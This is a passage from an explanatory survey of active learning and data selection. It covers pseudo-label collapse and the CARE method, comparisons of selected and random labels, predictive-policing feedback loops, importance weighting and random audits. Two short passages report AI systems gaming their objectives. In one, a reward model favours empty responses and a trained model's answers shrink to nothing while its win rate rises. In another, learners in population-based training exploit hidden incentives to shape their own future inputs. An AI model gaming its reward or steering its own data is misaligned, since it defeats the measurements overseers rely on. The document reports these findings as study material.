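Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because everyone can agree on the right answer. In a common training method, a language model writes eight answers to a problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average of the eight rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

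If nobody knows the right answer, the program can use the most common of the eight answers as a pseudo-label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The models' performance improved at first and then collapsed. Before each collapse, the share of majority answers that were correct fell steadily as training reinforced the wrong ones. Performance stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to leave out every problem with a wrong majority, which indicates that the wrong majorities were the main cause of the collapse.

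A majority vote can be wrong, as when five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are correct, and one is wrong in another way. Some wrong majorities do more damage than others, and Wang and colleagues measure the damage with the Corrective Advantage Gap, the distance between the eight advantages based on the true answer and the eight based on the majority vote.

| Answers | Number | Advantage by majority vote | Advantage by true answer | Difference |
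|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 5 | 0.77 | −0.58 | 1.35 |
| Correct | 2 | −1.29 | 1.73 | 3.02 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0.71 |

The gap is √(5 × 1.35² + 2 × 3.02² + 0.71²), or about 5.3. The largest possible gap for eight answers is 5.66, which occurs when the two sets of advantages are exact opposites. If the majority is right, the gap is 0.

Unlike uncertainty sampling, this ranking can prioritize problems on which the model looks very confident. If seven answers agree on a wrong result and one is correct, the gap is 5.66, so the true answer is well worth requesting. If all eight give the same wrong result, the gap is 0 because all the advantages are 0 with or without the true answer. This kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model has produced. The method would therefore give such a problem no priority, however serious the error.

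Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so a program has to predict the gap when deciding whether to request that answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of the eight answers and how the votes are divided.

1. The first classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. CARE keeps the most reliable problems, up to a quarter of the total depending on the model, and trains on their majority answers. It gives less weight to the less certain ones.
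2. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, and CARE calculates the expected gap from that.
3. CARE buys the true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps until it reaches its budget. It discards the rest.
4. The language model trains on the bought and kept problems, and the classifiers train on the newly bought answers.

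With a 20% budget, CARE might keep 16 problems from a batch of 64, request answers for another 13 and discard the remaining 35. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | No labels | 20%, random | 20%, CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
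| Qwen3, 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The researchers aim to report scores from the best version of the model saved during training, so the scores without labels may date from before the collapse. On logic puzzles, the largest Qwen3 model's score fell from 12.4% before training to 9.4% after training without labels and 10.5% with random labels. With CARE it scored 91.0%, close to the 92.7% it reached with all labels.

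Requesting correct answers to randomly chosen problems was thus hardly better than requesting none. The random method still trained on majority answers for the other 80% of problems, and the wrong ones continued to harm training. Another method had the same problem. It scored only 35.0% with the four-billion-parameter model, below CARE, even though it used the true answers to calculate every gap exactly. All the competing methods improved when the researchers trained them only on the requested answers. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful majority answers. The choice of labels also matters, since CARE did worse when it requested answers at random from the problems that the first classifier had not kept.

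With the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling at a 40% budget. But the researchers already had all the answers and counted each one as equally expensive. Problems where a model's most common answer is wrong, even though some of its answers are correct, are probably harder than average for people too. Labelling 20% of the problems could therefore cost considerably more than 20% of what it would cost to label them all.

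## How model-chosen data compares with random and human-chosen data

A selection method can need fewer labels than random choice and still cost more overall. An uneven comparison can also make it look better than it is. A fair one holds five things fixed:

- Label budget. Both methods get the same number of labels, of the same quality. Google's ad-safety study compared expert labels with crowd labels, so it did not meet this condition.
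- Starting point. Both begin with the same model and the same first batch of labelled examples.
- Tuning. The team picks the selection method and its settings in advance, as it would have to in a real project. Trying six methods and reporting the best one gives selection six chances to beat random choice by luck.
- Computation. The cost includes scoring the pool and retraining after each batch.
- Test set. It comes from the inputs the system will meet, and the program that supplied the training labels does not grade it.

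One run in *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows why the last condition matters. The same reward model chose the better response in each training pair and scored the trained language model, a small version of Gemma. Within 500 training steps, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. Yet the win rate against the original model rose from 50% to over 70%, because the reward model scored empty responses higher than real ones.

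### Text classification

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, met most of these conditions. They took four collections of short texts with known labels, set aside 20% of each for testing, and used the rest as the pool. Every method started with the same random 2.5% of the pool and requested labels until it had 20%. They compared the results at 10% and 20% with those from random samples of the same size, and averaged ten runs.

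The experiments covered three kinds of classifier, two of them small neural networks, and examples were chosen by entropy, by committee or by BALD. The table shows how often the selected data gave higher accuracy than random data. In the last column, one classifier chose the data and a different one trained on them.

| Texts | Same classifier | Different classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective statements | 16 of 16 | 19 of 32 |
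| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | 10 of 32 |
| Questions sorted by subject | 7 of 16 | 8 of 32 |
| Film reviews | 6 of 16 | 11 of 32 |
| Total | 39 of 64 | 48 of 128 |

With the same classifier, selection did better in 61% of the comparisons, but in only 23 of 48 (48%) if the first dataset is left out. The largest gain was 3.7 percentage points and the largest loss was 8.1.

The methods look better if the best one is picked after the results are known, since at least one beat random choice for 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and sample size. But if each method had an even chance of beating random choice and the results were independent, at least one of two methods would win 75% of the time, and at least one of three would win 88% of the time. A team with a real project can't pick afterwards because, as with stopping rules, comparing the methods would take the extra labels it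 hoped to save.

Model-chosen data did better on the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat randomly chosen data. The gain was 0.3 to 1.7 points when the same model chose the data and trained on them.

### Reusing the data with another model

The last column of the table matters because labelled datasets usually stay in use after the models that chose them have been replaced. A model selects examples it is uncertain about, and its successor may be uncertain about different ones. In Lowell and colleagues' text experiments, classifiers trained on data selected by a different model did better than those trained on random data only 37.5% of the time.

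Newer models reuse data chosen by another model more successfully. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Each model trained on data that one of the others had chosen by entropy, core-set selection or BADGE, on four datasets. The researchers ran each of the 72 resulting transfers 20 times, with up to 1,500 labels. They measured performance by the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

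Averaged over the whole labelling process, the transferred data did significantly better than random data in 40 cases and significantly worse in 17, with no clear difference in 15. Without the first 500 labels, it did significantly better in 56 cases and significantly worse in 5, with no clear difference in 11, so transferring data is riskier when the dataset is small.

BADGE transferred best over the whole process. It beat random data in 20 of 24 transfers, while entropy beat random data in 10 and did worse in 11. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy picks many similar examples from one stretch of the boundary between labels, and that different models begin on different stretches. BADGE spreads its choices along the whole boundary, which is roughly the same for all three models. With more labels, entropy covers the boundary too, and the two methods transferred about equally well after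 the first 500 labels.

Both studies used the dataset of questions sorted by subject. Selected data did better in only 8 of 32 transfers in the older study, but in 16 of 18 in the newer one after the first 500 labels. The models' earlier training is a likely reason for the difference, though the two studies also used different selection methods and measured success differently.

### Examples that a model can't learn

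Selection can fail for a reason that better uncertainty estimates don't fix. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods with five models that answer questions about pictures, on four datasets whose pools ranged from 4,000 to 900,000 questions. No method reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

To find out why, they trained a model on an entire pool and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, that probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge, or had several right answers, like "What is on the shelf?" The researchers call these questions collective outliers because they form groups, unlike isolated labelling mistakes.

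Some questions teach the model little even after they are labelled. Uncertainty sampling favours them because the model can't answer them, and core-set selection favours them because they look unlike the labelled ones. The model remains uncertain after training on them and requests more like them. Random selection uses only 25–30% of its labelling budget on these questions.

When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the problem, but a team couldn't use this method in practice, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier between rounds, using the labels collected so far, to recognise unlearnable examples.

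Whether a question is unlearnable depends partly on the model. Current models can read text in pictures, so questions about words on cars may now be worth labelling. The question about the shelf would still have several right answers.

### Recent comparisons and the cost of choosing

Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They compared random choice with entropy, BALD, core-set selection and BADGE. Each method started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, and they repeated every run ten times.

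No method reliably beat random choice, though entropy came closest. With human labels, entropy's final F1 score was 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than that of random choice for all four models. With labels from GPT-5.2, it was higher for two models, equal for one and lower for the other.

The study also tested whether choosing examples still makes sense when a language model can label all of them. The 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 comments for $28. For three of the four models, training on GPT-5.2's labels gave F1 scores 4.8 to 6.8 points higher than training on the 530 comments chosen by entropy. The fourth model scored about the same either way. People still had to label the test comments. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also made more of their errors with over 90% confidence, which would make those errors harder to find later by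 looking for uncertain predictions.

Cheap labels make it harder to recover the cost of selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one cycle of collecting preferences and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Suppose a graphics processor costs $4 an hour and each cycle uses 64 labels. The labels cost $5.31 at the 8.3 cents each that Hakimi and colleagues paid people, and the extra computation costs 19 cents. Selection then pays for itself if it reduces the number of labels by about 3.5%. With GPT-5.2, which costs about a tenth of a cent per label, the labels cost only 7 cents, so selection pays for itself only if it reduces their number by about 70%.

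Active selection seemed to make some training runs more stable. When the researchers trained the small Gemma model to avoid harmful responses, under two of the reward models its average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 and 12 points with random pairs but hardly changed with selected pairs. However, each average came from only three runs, and the pattern reversed in one instruction-following test, where a Llama model's score fell 9 points with selected pairs and rose 1 point with random pairs.

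The study tested only one selection method, which favours pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. Google DeepMind's method, which did beat random selection, instead chooses pairs by disagreement.

Some selection methods choose examples for a prompt rather than for training. A language model can often do a task better if its prompt contains a worked example, so a good example may be worth paying to label. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested whether the model's activations reveal which examples will help. For each task, they took about 1,000 candidates, placed each one before every test question and measured the model's accuracy. They compared this accuracy with simple statistics of the activations, such as their variance and largest value.

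The correlation was never stronger than 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On a set of science questions, none of the statistics identified the best example, and some examples made the model less accurate than it was with no examples. Osman and colleagues did not train probes on the activations, so their result is evidence against these simple statistics more than against activations in general. It also doesn't show how the statistics would compare with random choice.

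### Finding rare failures in production

Random selection does much worse relative to other methods when the cases of interest are rare. OpenAI faced this problem when building a classifier to detect content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. They drew examples for labelling in three ways: at random, from texts with a high score for some category, and from texts with a score near 50%.

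To test this mixture, they trained one classifier on it and another on random samples. Both started with 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's users, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. Undesired content made up 40% of the mixture and 3.4% of the random samples. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the mixture and 0.03% of the random samples, or about 40 examples compared with two over the three rounds. The classifier trained on the mixture did better in all eight categories on the same validation set. Since the mixture also included high-scoring texts, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from uncertainty sampling.

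Facebook used uncertainty to look for errors in a virtual assistant. In *AutoNLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) drew 10,000 requests at random from about a million made in one month, and another 10,000 on which the assistant's language-understanding model was least confident. The assistant failed at 1,394 of the random requests and 5,620 of the uncertain ones, about four times as many. An automated check counted a task as successful if the assistant ended with a response rather than an error message, so a fluent wrong answer would count as a success. Some failures may also have had causes other than misunderstanding the request.

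On a separate test set, only 27% of the misunderstood requests had an uncertainty above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed most errors. The method still worked because the team could label only 1% of the requests, and the most uncertain 1% contained many failures.

AutoNLU also helped linguists fix the errors. When the training data lacked a failed request such as "Play my holiday cooking playlist", the program turned it into a template and generated new examples with other playlist names. Retraining on these examples fixed 789 of 1,207 errors, about ten times as many as the linguists had fixed by hand in the previous three months. Linguists still had to review the generated requests, because some were nonsensical or wrongly labelled.

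Accuracy on a random sample of real requests rose from 93.9% to 95.0%. Adding five copies of each failed request, without any templates, raised it to 95.4%. The fourfold figure shows that selecting requests by uncertainty finds failures efficiently. But Sethi and colleagues did not train a model on the same number of randomly chosen requests, so the figure does not show how much more a model learns from those failures than from random requests.

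### People who search for failures

People can also look for failures on purpose, as in *Beat the Machine*. Before OpenAI released new versions of its classifier, testers found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#" and could mistake "I hate black cats!" for hate speech. The team then added examples written to correct such mistakes.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) organised this kind of search on a large scale. The model's task was to decide, given a short passage, whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid workers received a passage and one of these labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would classify incorrectly. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked the successful attempts. After each of three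 rounds, the researchers used the collected examples to train a stronger model for the workers to attack.

One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat, and the model wrongly marked the statement as correct. In a sample of the statements that fooled the model, 58% required reasoning or outside facts. Others relied on numbers, idioms or wordplay.

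This search can reveal shortcuts that uncertainty scores would miss. On SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, a model given only the statements, not the passages, got 72% right, while guessing would get about a third. Certain words in a statement make one label more likely regardless of the passage. A model that relies on these words can be confident and usually right throughout the old dataset, so its uncertainty gives little sign of the problem. A person can write a statement for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Nie and colleagues did not measure how many of the workers' examples uncertainty sampling would have found.

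To see whether the gains carried over to ordinary data, the researchers replaced part of the ordinary training data with the workers' examples, keeping the total the same. The table gives a RoBERTa model's accuracy in per cent. MNLI is another older dataset.

| Test examples | Ordinary training data | With workers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' round 1 | 48.0 | 73.3 |
| Workers' round 2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
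| Workers' round 3 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| SNLI | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.8 |

The model got much better at the workers' examples and stayed the same on ordinary ones. Some of the improvement extended to tests that other researchers had written. Adding the workers' examples raised accuracy on a numerical reasoning test from 62% to 81%, but had almost no effect on a negation test.

Datasets with the same number of examples can take different amounts of work to collect. Workers needed nearly five minutes on average for each verified error, and the work got harder as the models improved. Verified errors made up 18% of attempts in the first round but only 8% in the second. Researchers later built Dynabench, a 2021 platform, to make this kind of collection easier, and Markov and colleagues planned a similar interface for OpenAI's testers.

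### When selection is worth its cost

The best-supported condition is that the cases of interest are rare. A round of 2,000 random labels at OpenAI would contain, on average, less than one hateful threat. In the TikTok study, about 22% of the test comments were hostile, so even a few hundred random labels would include plenty of examples. Hostile comments were this common partly because a language model had already cut 278,000 comments down to the 26,000 that concerned immigration, for about $6. Making the cases of interest more common was much of what active selection did at OpenAI, and here random choice benefited from the filter as much as the other methods did.

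Selection also has to take little work compared with labelling. It took Facebook very little extra work, because the assistant already stored a confidence score with every request. Generating and scoring extra responses just to choose between them is harder to justify, especially if another model supplies the labels.

There is little direct evidence about label quality, apart from Krause and Chang's warning that their method needs very good labels. In the TikTok study, annotators agreed only moderately about which comments were hostile. Uncertainty sampling tends to request labels for borderline comments, so the annotators' disagreements may have reduced its advantage.

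A good starting model can learn from examples that a weaker one can't, and the later transfer results suggest that the data it selects are safer to reuse. But it also has less to gain from careful selection, which may partly explain the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The largest model in that study had seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

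## Feedback loops from collecting data only where the model looks

A system that collects data only where its model predicts problems learns little about other cases. If it requests labels only for cases where the model is unsure, annotators never see the model's confident errors, and the retrained model repeats them. Because the model's predictions determine which cases people check, the results seem to confirm those predictions.

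The underlying problem is sampling bias, a systematic difference between the data collected and the data the system will receive in use. Some sampling bias is deliberate and useful. For example, OpenAI's content classifier improved when its training examples included far more undesired content than random samples contained. Sampling bias does harm when it hides a mistake or when someone treats the selected cases as typical.

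### A threshold that stays wrong

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which even unlimited labels don't help. The inputs lie on a line in four groups. The learner has to choose a threshold and label inputs to its left "no" and inputs to its right "yes".

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | No |
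| 2 | 5% | Yes |
| 3 | 5% | No in the left half, yes in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Yes |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It gets only the left half of group 3 wrong, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels and then always queries the input closest to its current threshold. If it starts with ten, there is a 60% chance that none comes from group 2. In that case, it puts the threshold near the middle of the line, in group 3. All its later queries fall in group 3, and the threshold settles where "no" turns into "yes" within that group. The error is 5%, because all of group 2 lies on the wrong side of the threshold. But the threshold fits every label the learner has collected, so the mistake doesn't show up in the training data.

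Cohn and colleagues' network missed a whole triangle of positive cases in the same way. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen describe a "missed cluster effect" in text classification, where active learning can overlook entire clusters of relevant documents.

One solution is to keep every threshold that might still be the best. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that after the first random labels, these include all the thresholds between the two outer groups. They disagree about group 2, so the learner has to query it. If the labels are noisy, the learner keeps every rule whose error is close to the lowest so far. Where all the remaining rules agree on a label, it fills in that label without asking anyone. If the label is wrong, the measured error of every remaining rule changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Like Cohn and colleagues' region of uncertainty,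 the set of remaining rules is impractical to compute exactly for a large neural network.

In Dasgupta and Hsu's solution, a program arranges the unlabelled inputs into a tree of nested clusters, then requests labels for random members. It splits clusters whose labels are mixed and concentrates later queries on those that remain mixed. It treats a cluster as settled only after the labels of its randomly chosen members agree. If the inputs divide into m nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to m.

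This method can still waste queries. Suppose half of the inputs form a cluster where 5% of the labels differ from the majority, and the other half form a cluster whose labels are evenly mixed. The program queries the second cluster ten times as often, even if splitting it further never helps and splitting the first would remove all of the first cluster's errors.

### Patrols that follow their own records

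Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the crimes the patrols discover become new records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day, the program draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds another ball of that colour.

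Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of days spent in A and 11% of days spent in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If patrols start out evenly divided, the chance of a new record each day is 5% for A and 5.5% for B, so B gets 52.4% of the new records, which is the right share. But once B also gets 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and at 54.8% of the patrols it produces 57.1%. The extra patrols in B lead to extra records there, which the program treats as evidence that B has more crime.

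Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%, though this can take an extremely long time when the rates are so close. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and never loses any, the average trend brings B to 90% only after about 300 billion records. Bigger differences in crime speed this up, and so does forgetting old records, because recent patrols then have more influence.

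Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Other simulations of the model used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols in proportion to these rates would give the first district 56.7%. Over 1,000 simulated days, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the first district's share approached 100%.

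Including crimes that residents report can reduce the distortion, since these records don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland district 59.9% of the patrols, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

#### Discarding some of the records

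To correct the loop, the program draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the program discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The chance of adding a record is then 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.9% a day for A and 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.99% for B. The ratio is 10 to 11, which is correct, and it stays the same however patrols are currently divided. The program doesn't apply this filter to crimes reported by residents.

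The correction keeps only about 19% of the discoveries in this example, but it doesn't require changing the prediction software because it only filters the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol, a commercial system. The share of patrols varied widely between simulated runs without the filter. Adding the filter kept the share around the correct value, though it was still noisy.

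The correction works only if the program chooses districts at random with known probabilities, every district keeps some chance of a visit, and officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate. If officers stop and search people more readily in A, they will find more crime per visit there, and the filter will preserve that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might therefore fail.

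#### Evidence from other cities

Older methods can produce the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive systems with hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers where recorded crime is high. Both came to send patrols in a biased way. The predictive systems were more accurate and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the bias sent more patrols to White neighbourhoods, unlike in an earlier Oakland simulation.

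Evidence from real patrols is weaker. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests. But it didn't measure where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm, and the analysts' choices may have been biased too.

Patrols can be unfair even when they rely on victims' reports. Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims report less crime, regardless of the true rate.

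### Why selected cases give the wrong error rate

Selection distorts the error rate that a team measures even when it doesn't hide any group completely. Suppose a model errs on 1% of the 900 easy cases in a pool and on 30% of the 100 hard cases. The team labels 10 easy cases and 90 hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the pool | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected errors in the pool | 9 | 30 | 39 |
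| Cases labelled | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Expected errors among them | 0.1 | 27 | 27.1 |
| Weight of each labelled case | 90 | 1.11 | – |
| Weighted errors | 9 | 30 | 39 |

The true error rate is 3.9%, but the rate among the labelled cases is 27.1%. To correct this, the team weights each case by the inverse of its probability of selection. An easy case had a 10 in 900 chance, so it counts as 90 cases. A hard one had a 90 in 100 chance, so it counts as about 1.11. The weighted total is 39 errors in 1,000 cases, or 3.9%. Ensign and colleagues' filter applies the same idea, but discards records from heavily patrolled districts instead of giving them less weight.

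The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If the team finds 27 errors among the hard cases and none among the easy ones, the estimate is 3%. Finding none among the ten easy cases is the most likely result, but a single error there would raise the estimate to 12%. With a large pool of the same composition, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 100 random cases. A less extreme selection of 66 easy cases and 34 hard ones lowers the standard error to about 1.4 points.

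### Training with importance weights

The same weights can correct training. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, developed a method for inputs that arrive one at a time:

1. The learner calculates a probability p of requesting the label. In one version, p is high when the rules still under consideration disagree strongly about the input.
2. It requests the label with probability p.
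3. If it gets the label, it gives the example a weight of 1/p.
4. It chooses the rule with the lowest weighted error.

If p is 0.2, the learner labels one in five such inputs and counts each of them five times, so on average every input counts once. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out, the learner can calculate this correction exactly because it set the probabilities itself.

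Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the learner approaches the best available rule as long as p never falls below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 10% in Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the learner labels at least a tenth of the inputs from group 2. The weighted errors of the two thresholds approach their true values of 5% and 2.5%, so the learner eventually switches to the better one.

Very small probabilities produce very large weights, so a few examples can dominate training. Under the worst-case bound, the method could need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning, where p is the minimum probability. For a minimum of 10%, that is 200 times as many.

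The experiments went much better than this. One version set the probability of requesting each label by the disagreement among ten decision trees, with a minimum of 10%. On five standard datasets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was within one percentage point of training on all the labels on four datasets, and 3.1 points lower on the fifth. The paper does not report results for random samples of the same size, so choosing labels at random may have achieved some of the same saving.

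#### When the correction makes training worse

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted the weights to a fixed pool, from which the learner picks each example at most once. If the pool has N examples and the budget is M labels, the m-th example gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability that the learner would pick that example from those still unlabelled. If it picks uniformly at random, every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 examples and a budget of 100 labels, the first example picked gets a weight of 0.55 if its probability was twice the uniform one, and 1.90 if it was half.

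The weights improved linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. A straight line can't follow every point, so too many unusual points pull it away from the rest. For neural networks that classified small images, the weights removed the bias from the error estimate but left performance about the same or slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low. Active learning selects hard examples, which makes the training error too high. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the one from active learning. The experiments used fairly small networks and simple images, so the balance could be different in other settings. The researchers recommend the weights for measuring a finished model's error on separate test cases, because the model was not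 fitted to those cases.

### Random queries and random audits

Reweighting the data can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. If a program always takes the 300 highest-scoring photographs, it learns nothing about the error rate among the others. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed share of the queries at random and the rest by score.

Random queries find rare mistakes slowly when they make up only a small share of the labels. In the earlier pool of 100,000 photographs, the model gets 900 wrong with high confidence. If 30 of the 300 labels in each round go to random photographs, those labels have about a 24% chance of catching at least one of these errors in a single round and about a 93% chance over ten rounds.

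The US Internal Revenue Service runs both random and targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, with fixed proportions for different types of taxpayer. It uses only these random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that predicts which returns are worth auditing, so the model isn't trained on returns it selected.

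Random audits are expensive and burden people who have paid the right amount. The researchers therefore used data from past random audits to simulate a system that combines targeted and random selection. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of underpayment across the whole population. Even a small share of random choices greatly reduced the bias. Another method grouped returns by predicted risk and picked at random within each group, drawing more often from the riskier groups. Since every return had a known chance of selection, weighting could remove the bias completely. This method brought in comparable amounts of money, but its population estimates varied more.

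A team can also keep a random audit sample separate from training. Suppose it checks 300 random cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. After n cases without an error, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

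This limit covers the average over all inputs. If a type of sign makes up 0.2% of the inputs, there is a 55% chance that 300 random photographs contain no example of it, and the model could misread it every time. The team can audit important rare groups separately if it knows about them.

The sample must also come from the inputs the system will receive. A random sample of police records omits unrecorded crimes, and a random sample of photographs that cars uploaded because a trigger fired contains only what the trigger detected. If the auditors rely on the model's answers, they may repeat its mistakes. Once the audited cases enter the training set, the team needs a new sample to test the next model.

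### When a learner changes its own inputs

A system's decisions can change what people record, and they can also change the people or events the system makes predictions about. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Suppose a news service's recommender predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 60% for the other half, so its measured accuracy is 75%. If the recommendations drive the second half away, measured accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender predicts neither group any better. Shifts that a model causes in its data can also be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

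Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would exploit such an opportunity. In one test, the learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by one point. The researchers trained the learner to consider only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect. If it cooperated, it was giving up immediate reward for a higher reward in the next round.

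Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward was the same as before. Those that had cooperated earlier were now in better situations and scored higher, so the procedure copied them.

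This can also happen without such a procedure. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs when set to consider only immediate reward. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous one, so its cooperative actions tend to coincide with good situations. The method can then wrongly attribute the earlier action's benefit to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and how much the article interested them affected how likely they were to return. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. With or without this training, the audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The researchers built these shifts into the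 simulation, so the experiment shows that a training procedure can increase them, but not how often real recommenders cause them.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of any change the first one makes. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

A random audit alone doesn't reveal this kind of shift. After the harder users have left the news service, an audit of the remaining ones would correctly find 90% accuracy. To notice the change, the service would have to compare its current users with its earlier ones, or keep a random group of users whose articles aren't chosen by the recommender.

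## Feedback loops from training on the model's own labels

A feedback loop can distort which cases a system collects, even when people or instruments supply the labels. If the model supplies them, the loop can distort the labels too. Training on a wrong pseudo-label makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. When the model later answers a similar question several times, more of its answers agree on the mistake, so the new pseudo-label looks more reliable than the old one.

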